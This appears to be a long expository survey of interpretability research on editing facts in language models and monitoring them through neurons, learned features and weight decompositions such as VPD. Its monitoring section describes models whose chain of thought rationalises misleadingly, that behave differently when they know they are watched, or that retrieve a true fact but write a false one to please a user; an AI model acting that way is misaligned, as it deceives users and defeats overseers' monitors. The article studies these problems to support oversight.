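# Knowledge editing and white-box monitoring through the decomposed components of language models

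## The case for editing and monitoring a model through its components

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers try to split a network into parts and work out what each part does. They hope to use these parts to edit a model's knowledge and monitor its behaviour. To correct an outdated or harmful answer, an engineer would change only the part responsible. To monitor the model, people or programs would watch the parts while it runs and catch unwanted behaviour that isn't apparent from its text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), discusses both applications. Both require that large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, can be split into parts with identifiable functions.

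### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Paris is a city in the country of", a decent model puts most of the probability on "France". It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The numbers it computes from the weights for a particular input are called activations. The edits discussed here change weights, and the monitors read activations.

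Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that makes its parts easier to distinguish. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer (GPT-3 has 96) then adds to that vector in turn. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. A final step, the unembedding, converts the total at the last position into scores for the next token.

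Each transformer layer has an attention layer and an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions: it consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head reads from the residual stream at some tokens and writes to the stream at another. In the example, something about Paris has to reach the word "of", because the model makes its prediction there. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") handles each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The hidden units in the middle are the neurons. For the token at position *i* and layer *l*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole thing as

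$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP adds.

Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, it makes sense to ask how much any one piece contributed to "France". But the same design makes the pieces hard to separate. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, so they have to share dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also need not mean anything, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

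A component here is any part into which an analyst divides a model, such as a neuron, a feature learned by a second network, or a piece of the weights. Parameter decomposition, for example, writes the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any one input. A mechanism is the part of the model's computation that does one job. A good component should match one mechanism, but a given way of dividing the model may not produce such components.

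### Switching parts off and measuring the difference

The basic experiment is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes. Suppose that a handful of neurons carries the fact about Paris. An experimenter sets their activations to zero and runs the prompt again. The probability of "France" collapses, so the neurons evidently mattered. Experimenters also replace a component's activation with its average or a random value instead of zero. If the component is a piece of the weights, they can instead scale it down by any amount, up to removing it entirely.

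A collapse in the model's answer when a component is removed is weak evidence that the component is specific to one fact, because removing a component that the model needs for all English text would also cause a collapse. Testing that the component can be removed without harm where the model doesn't use it is just as important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds its decomposition method around this second test. If the model doesn't use certain parameters on an input, removing them, wholly or partly, should leave its output on that input intact. A component for the Paris fact should therefore be needed when the model is asked which country Paris is in, but not when it is closing a bracket in computer code.

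To say how much an output has changed, researchers commonly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If *P* is the original set of next-token probabilities and *Q* the set after the change, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

summed over every token *x*. Identical predictions give zero. Take a made-up case in which only two tokens are possible and the original model gives "France" 90% and "Italy" 10%. If the altered model gives 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04 (with natural logarithms); if it swaps the two, giving "Italy" 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. An engineer who wants to move Paris to Italy is after a large value on questions about which country Paris is in and a value near zero on nearly everything else. Meng and colleagues put this measure inside their editing procedure, ROME, which overwrites one fact in one MLP layer: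 while choosing what to write, it penalises any drift in how the model continues a prompt of the form "Paris is a".

### What an edit has to do

Editing research usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is in the country of, France). An edit supplies a new object, such as Italy. Test edits are often deliberately false because a model may already favour a true new answer, and producing that answer after the edit wouldn't show that the edit worked.

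Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, describe three standard requirements for an edit, which go by various names.

| Demand | Names in the literature | Test after moving Paris to Italy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edit takes effect | reliability, efficacy | "Paris is a city in the country of" now continues with "Italy" |
| It carries over to paraphrases | generality, generalization | "Anyone who lives in Paris lives in the country of" also continues with "Italy" |
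| It leaves unrelated facts alone | locality, specificity | Lyon is still in France, and Paris is still on the Seine |

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives a more practical example. After an update, a model should answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" both when someone asks who the president of Mexico is and when someone asks who currently leads the country.

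Most of the difficulty is in deciding which facts count as unrelated. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for editors, distinguishes facts that share nothing with the edited one from facts that share its subject, relation or object. For the Paris edit, these would include the river in Paris, the country Lyon is in, and the capital of Italy. An edit is more likely to damage facts close to the edited one, so a test that samples only distant facts can miss the damage. Meng and colleagues encountered this problem on an older benchmark, zsRE. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different methods, so all seven appeared harmless.

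Their own benchmark, CounterFact, pairs each false fact with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still correct. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the new statement, succeeded on every edit to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and on 96.6% of the paraphrases, but only 10.3% of the neighbours kept their answer, compared with 83.0% before editing. When the researchers limited how far any weight could move, 78.6% of the neighbours kept their answer, but the edit carried over to only 47.9% of the paraphrases. In a sample of text generated by GPT-2 XL, after two other editing methods changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. Editing through components is supposed to succeed on the edit, the paraphrases and the neighbours at once, which is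 harder than succeeding on one or two of them.

An editor's measured success also depends on the scoring rule. CounterFact counts an edit as successful when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would produce neither. Pohl and colleagues rescored four editors on it. MEMIT, which writes many facts into the weights at once, ranked first of the four on GPT-J under CounterFact's own rule, with 0.866, but last, with 0.312, when each token of the new answer had to be the model's top choice. Searching for the answer anywhere in longer generated text can produce false matches. Asked to complete a sentence about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one edited model wrote about parliament, then said that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and scored a match for "Rome".

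More recent benchmarks also test whether an edit changes the facts that follow from it. If an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model's answer to who the prime minister's spouse is should change as well. The three demands don't make clear which of these facts should change. If an edit moves Paris to Italy, the Eiffel Tower should logically move too, but a test that lists the tower among the neighbouring facts would record that as an off-target effect, meaning a change on inputs the edit was not meant to touch. Evaluators have to decide which facts follow from an edit before they can measure whether it changed too much.

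### What a monitor has to do

The usual way to oversee a language model is to give its transcript to a second model that looks for misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read that too and catch things that the final answer conceals. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites findings that this reasoning often omits what drove the answer, that it is sometimes a misleading rationalisation, and that such monitors become less reliable when the model has information that someone is watching. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) also worry that future models may write less transparent reasoning, or none.

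In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) define white-box monitoring as using a model's internal activations to predict properties of its behaviour. The uses they list include predicting whether an answer will be good, detecting made-up facts and watching for safety problems. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations for labelled examples. Companies already use probes to detect misuse of models that serve the public. A monitor built on components would also aim to identify which mechanisms were involved.

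Suppose a model writes that Paris is in Italy. A monitor that reads only the text can flag the error, but it can't easily determine whether the model lacks the fact, someone has edited the fact, or the model retrieved "France" and then wrote "Italy" because the user seemed to want that answer. Only the third case matters for deception. A white-box monitor might catch it by detecting that the components for Paris and France were active when the model wrote "Italy". It would have to do this however the question was phrased, without raising an alarm when Paris came up in another context.

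The last requirement is hard to meet because much of what is active inside a model is related to the topic but not to the answer the model will give. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, examined which tokens a model favours after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". France came first, but Paris came third, although it is not a country. The study attributes this to attention heads that extract facts about the subject whether or not the question calls for them. A monitor could correctly detect that "Paris" was active there, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a sign of what the model was about to answer.

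### Four premises

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as a matter of decomposing it, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. As an argument for editing and monitoring, this comes to four premises:

1. Separable mechanisms carry the model's knowledge and behaviour.
2. Some method of decomposition can find those mechanisms.
3. People or machines can describe the resulting components well enough to act on the descriptions.
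4. Changing a component affects only its target, and reading a component reveals only its target.

Separability is the deepest of these assumptions, and it is made partly for convenience. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into functional units. They acknowledge in a footnote that this presupposes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a piece of knowledge may sit in large mechanisms that overlap with others. The simple grammar of "Paris is in France" is no reason to expect the model to store the fact as a single, separate object. The model could connect Paris to France through the French language, the Seine, the French government and many other associations. Removing any one of these would then leave the rest able to supply the answer, and removing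 all of them would damage much else in the model. Attempts to trace a fact to one site and overwrite it there test this assumption, as do attempts to recover knowledge that an edit seemed to have deleted.

Even if the mechanisms are there, dividing a network into neurons, attention heads or layers may miss them, because these units don't always correspond to single computations. One response is to train a second, sparser network that imitates part of the first and is easier to read. Bushnaq and colleagues argue for decomposing the weights themselves instead, because the imitation computes in a different form from the original, so a finding about it doesn't show which of the original weights to change. The comparison between neurons, learned features and pieces of weights tests this second premise. Finding a mechanism also may not help with editing. Even when an experiment correctly identifies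 where a model recalls a fact, that place might be no better than another for changing it.

A component's description may help people understand it but still be too inaccurate to guide an edit. For example, a component labelled "French cities" because it is active on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" could also be active on French surnames that were not in the sample. An engineer who relied on the label when editing the component would also change how the model handles those surnames. Edits that people design by hand from their understanding of what a component does directly test the third premise, as do monitors that report in terms of labelled components.

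The premise about isolation can hold for editing but fail for reading, or the reverse, so each needs its own test. The test for editing is how far an edit spreads, both to the consequences it should have and to facts that should stay the same. The test for reading is whether white-box monitors catch what they should without constant false alarms, and whether they add anything to a good monitor of the text. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies that found no consistent advantage in using activations over text alone, so the benefit of looking inside the model has to be shown case by case.

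Sharkey and colleagues think that monitoring may need less decomposition than editing, and the Paris example suggests why. A monitor needs only an internal pattern that reliably accompanies the behaviour. The model can also use that pattern for other purposes, as long as those don't set off the alarm, whereas editing the pattern would disturb all of them. A probe can therefore learn a pattern from labelled examples, without anyone first dividing the model into mechanisms or describing what the pattern does. But it needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get for a kind of deception that no one has yet seen. Mechanistic anomaly detection has been proposed for that situation. It would flag an output because an unusual set of mechanisms produced it, without anyone having to say what those mechanisms do, though it would still need some way to tell one mechanism from another.

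## What counts as a component: neurons, learned features and pieces of weights

To edit one mechanism in a language model, or flag an unusual one, researchers first have to decide where one mechanism stops and the next begins. The three main candidates for a component are neurons, the features that a second network learns from the model's activations, and pieces of the weights. The choice determines what an engineer would change to make the model place Paris in Italy, and what else that edit might disturb.

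### Why researchers turned away from neurons

On each token, a neuron computes a single number, its activation. The MLP layer multiplies that number by a vector that belongs to the neuron and adds the result to the residual stream. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron *i* on input *x* and $w_i$ is its vector, the layer's whole contribution is

$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Each neuron's output weight vector is a column of the layer's second weight matrix, so it stays the same for every input. Engineers can therefore find neurons without training anything, and they know which weights to change to edit one.

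Many neurons are active on inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from work on a small language model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. A rater in that project scored neurons from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

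The usual explanation is superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can therefore represent each concept as a pattern across several neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. The patterns interfere slightly, which does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. On this account, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and an engineer who changed a neuron to alter one fact would damage whatever else shared it.

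### Learned features

If the concepts are patterns across neurons, a second network might be able to recover the patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector *x* from the model, passes it through a hidden layer much wider than *x*, and tries to rebuild *x* on the other side:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

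ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* says how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that the feature stands for. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

so the SAE has to rebuild *x* accurately while paying a price λ for every unit of feature activation. The cheapest solution uses few features at a time. The vector at the token "Paris" might come out as a strong dose of a feature for French cities, some of a feature for capitals, and a little of a feature for travel writing, with tens of thousands of others at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest activations.

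A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. An SAE therefore describes what the model represents at one point, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Researchers must choose the dictionary size for both kinds of network, because the original model doesn't determine it. With a larger dictionary, training can lower the loss by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. A feature for French cities might become one for Paris in travel writing, another for Paris in political news, and so on. An engineer who edited only one of these Paris features would change the model's answer in some contexts but not in others. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, feature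 splitting could let a transcoder give every passage in the training data its own feature, and so memorise the data without finding anything general.

A deeper objection is that SAEs and transcoders describe only activations, which are the results of the model's computation. A transcoder has far more hidden units than the MLP layer it imitates and can compute things that the layer could not, so the model may have no set of weights that functions as a unit in the way the transcoder's French-cities feature does. There is also little reason to trust the transcoder to match the layer on text unlike its training data.

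Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that weights would be hard to read even with flawless features. Multiplying the matrices between two features gives a virtual weight, which measures how strongly one feeds the other. But features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and two features that never occur together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight when it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers saw many virtual weights whose two features were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone planning an edit from a diagram of these weights would see connections that the model doesn't use.

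### The 2026 case for neurons

Several groups responded in 2026 by going back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE. The most sweeping argument came in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire maintains that the field, Cammarata included, misread its founding examples.

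In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model, InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no interpretable neurons, which looked like strong evidence for superposition. But when Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements in architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition also predicts that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things together. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found instead that smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where larger versions had several for particular kinds of car.

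For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In modern models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, which pushes the residual stream in opposite directions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron developed during training. One neuron started as a detector of the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the pairing was arbitrary.

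Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one concept. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and nothing in the network determines whether to count these as one concept or three.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim more rigorously on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on each token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role that accounted for all or nearly all of their effect, although a few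 had several; one neuron for Colorado also had a rare role related to tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tested whether the description predicted the neuron's activity. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. For example, it wouldn't reveal that a neuron labelled "French cities" also responds to French surnames, because random text contains few of either. In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron and substituted activations that the judge had guessed for each token from the description. For strong activations only, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could have undone.

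Earlier work mostly judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Anthropic's case depends on looking instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and the automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name John, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

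They also tested whether each layer encodes information differently, which would make it hard to compare neurons from different depths. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons to detect harmful text.

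A neuron whose output has one clear meaning can still help the model recall many facts, which limits the use of this result for editing. An engineer who silenced the John neuron to make the model forget a password cracker would also weaken the model's recall of an evangelist.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number matters more than the share for anyone who hopes to follow the computation behind one answer. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 92.2% figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps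 about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule.

inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, though inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on which prompts researchers test, whereas the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Weak activations that hardly matter on average text could matter a great deal on a rare kind of prompt.

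The 2023 assessment of neurons now looks too negative. Newer work has shown that most strong activations have a describable meaning, which helps with interpreting a model, but it hasn't shown that a neuron, or a small group of them, corresponds to one mechanism. Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers, so they don't capture what attention does.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, in attention as well as in the MLP layers. Its smallest unit is a rank-one matrix, which has one direction that it reads from and one that it writes to. If *v* is the read direction and *u* the write direction, the piece turns an input *x* into

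$$(u v^\top)\,x = (v \cdot x)\,u$$

A rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ outputs the vector *u* scaled by how much of *v* the input contains. Bushnaq and colleagues call such a matrix a subcomponent when it is part of one of the model's weight matrices.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show why this could help an editor. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

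Piece A reads from (1, 1) and writes to (1, 0). Piece B reads from (1, −1) and writes to (1, 2). Suppose the vector (1, 1) reaches this matrix when the text is about Paris, and (1, −1) when the model has to close a bracket. The dot product of the Paris vector and B's read direction is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so B adds nothing to the matrix's output for that vector. Similarly, A adds nothing to the output for the bracket vector.

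| Change to the matrix | Output for Paris, (1, 1) | Output for the bracket, (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Halve B | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Remove B | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Remove A | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Make A write (0, 3) instead of (1, 0) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

The last row is a knowledge edit in miniature. The output for Paris changes completely and the output for the bracket stays exactly as it was, even though all four numbers in the matrix have changed, to

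$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

No single entry of *W* held the Paris behaviour, so an editor searching entry by entry would not have found it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how a real model completes emoticons by making the same kind of edit to a subcomponent's write direction.

The example is simple because each of its inputs uses only one piece. But the input (1, 0) contains some of both read directions, and the edit changes its output from (2, 2) to (1, 5). If such inputs are common, the edit has off-target effects no matter how well the pieces were chosen.

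The split into A and B is also only one of infinitely many. The same *W* is the sum of

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

which are both rank-one too. But with this split, Paris and the bracket each use both pieces, and removing either piece spoils both outputs. Nothing in *W* itself favours A and B. They are better only because of the inputs that actually occur, so a method for finding good pieces has to consult data.

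### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It aims to divide a model's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD was impractical. Every component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. The user had to specify in advance how many components an input should need, and even in toy models the method worked only when that guess was close. APD also used gradients to judge which components mattered, but gradients show the effect of a tiny change and can mislead about the effect of removing a component entirely.

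Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the successor to APD, uses rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. It measures importance by ablation instead of gradients. A subcomponent is important on an input to the extent that it can't be removed without changing the output. A small trained network predicts this importance, and SPD tests the predictions by ablating the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some on which APD had failed.

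Random ablations proved too weak a test for language models. With thousands of subcomponents, a harmful combination of ablations may be so rare that random sampling almost never finds it. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random ablations alone, a deliberate search could find combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds such a search to training, along with a new penalty for subcomponents that do too much.

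VPD keeps the original model fixed and writes each of its weight matrices as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where Δ is a remainder that holds whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. The sum may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. The remainder makes the total exact, and VPD always treats it as unimportant, which means that the model should work with or without it.

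Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The original model reads some text, and the program records its activations and predictions.
2. A second network reads those activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent there would change the output. A value of 0 means that the model should be able to do without any part of it.
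3. The program draws a mask *m* for every subcomponent, between its importance and 1: $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, with *r* anywhere from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask has to be 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If *g* is 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent may stay, vanish or shrink.
4. The model reads the text again with each subcomponent multiplied by its mask, and the program measures the KL divergence from the original predictions.
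5. The program adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changed predictions under random masks | unimportant subcomponents don't matter on average |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changed predictions under the most harmful masks that a search can find | they don't matter in bad combinations either |
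| Importance minimality | high importance values | the model needs few subcomponents per token |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are important on many tokens | each subcomponent does little |
| Remainder size | large entries in Δ | the subcomponents alone nearly add up to the weights |

The reconstruction losses would be low if the second network marked every subcomponent as important everywhere, since nothing could then be ablated. The minimality loss counteracts this by penalizing the network for marking subcomponents as important.

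The frequency loss deals with a subtler failure. A single rank-one piece can serve two unrelated jobs, for example by responding to strongly positive amounts of its read direction in one context and strongly negative amounts in another. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, and Cammarata counts a neuron's poles separately because of the same two-sidedness. Splitting the piece in two wouldn't lower the importance loss, because one half would still be important whenever the whole was. The frequency loss therefore grows slightly faster than in proportion to use. A subcomponent that is fully important on *n* tokens of a batch adds roughly $n \log_2(1+n)$ to the loss. One that is important on 500 tokens adds about 4,480, while two that are important on 250 tokens each add a total of about 3,990, so splitting the piece lowers the loss.

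### Why any combination must be removable

VPD requires that the output survive the removal of any selection of the unimportant subcomponents, by any amount. Removing them all together is a weaker test. Suppose that one subcomponent raises the score of "France" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would label both unimportant. An engineer who relied on that label and removed only one would unexpectedly shift the answer.

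Bushnaq and colleagues give a more drastic counterexample, in which every passage in the training data gets its own component. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own passage and is marked as unimportant everywhere else. One further component, unimportant on all passages, makes the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition passes the weaker test perfectly, because the model still gives the right output on each passage when only that passage's component is left on. But the decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model, and it would be no use on a new passage.

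The stricter test exposes the lookup table. If ten sentences mention Paris, the table has a full-strength copy of the Paris machinery for each. On any one sentence, that sentence's copy has to stay on, and the other nine are supposedly unimportant, so the test may leave any of them on too. One extra copy doubles the signal for "France", and all nine make it ten times as strong as it should be. This changes the output, so the reconstruction losses penalize the lookup table. The same penalty discourages feature splitting in general.

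The strict test would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the Paris answer and another for closing a bracket, a model that keeps both sets should still do both, because neither set can interfere where it is unimportant. Researchers could then combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of whole topics. Editing also requires that unimportant subcomponents can't interfere, because an edit leaves all the other subcomponents switched on.

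### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large public text dataset. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, giving the method 38,912 subcomponents. It used 9,972 of them; the others had an average importance of practically zero. About 205 subcomponents were important at a typical token, or 2.1% of those in use. The number per token ranged from about 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

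A short list of important subcomponents is useful only if they reproduce the model's behavior. The researchers report the loss under various masks. For each loss, they also report the share of total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
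| Unimportant subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Compute recovered is a severe measure because small improvements late in training take a lot of compute. A difference of 0.01 in the loss accounts for almost a fifth of the total. Even so, a model that uses only the 205 or so subcomponents VPD marks as important at each token is noticeably worse than the original. Its loss is about 8% higher, nearly three times the rise that the neuron studies allowed, though those studies left attention unchanged. Few methods report compute recovered. An SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

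The researchers compared VPD directly with transcoders on the same model by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. VPD did better than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders under each of three ways of counting units. But the test favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it still depended less than the transcoders on being tested the same way it was trained.

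The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one passage that didn't activate a unit from among several that did. After the researchers discarded importance values below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final predictions.

VPD's advantage on feature splitting was clearer. The researchers ran it with half to four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use (active at least once in a million tokens). When they gave transcoders larger dictionaries, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. That suggests the number of subcomponents VPD uses reflects something about the model, while the number of features a transcoder uses mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size.

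Researchers usually treat a whole attention head as the unit, and in this model one head in the second layer directs most of its attention to the previous token. Using VPD, the researchers found a pair of subcomponents behind this behaviour whose weights extend over several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix made very little difference. Changing only that head would therefore have left part of the mechanism unchanged.

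The number of subcomponents also bears on the dispute over neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons, more than the subcomponents in use across all its matrices, including attention. If the neurons were each shared by unrelated concepts, one would expect VPD to find more subcomponents than neurons. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026), written by a contributor to VPD, gives this as one reason for thinking that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, along with the argument that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. However, the count could also be low because the decomposition misses some of the model's mechanisms, and the loss figures show that it does miss some.

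These results all come from one very small model. The network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of data may take less compute.

### When unimportant pieces matter

The most serious weakness appears when the search for harmful masks runs longer. The researchers used an optimiser to adjust the masks of a trained decomposition's unimportant subcomponents, step by step, to push the predictions as far as possible from the original model's.

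| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps the model's text is impaired but not complete nonsense. After 320 steps the model does far worse than uniform guessing. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8, so a divergence of 40 means the model is nearly certain of wrong answers. The search could alter only subcomponents that VPD had classified as unnecessary to the model.

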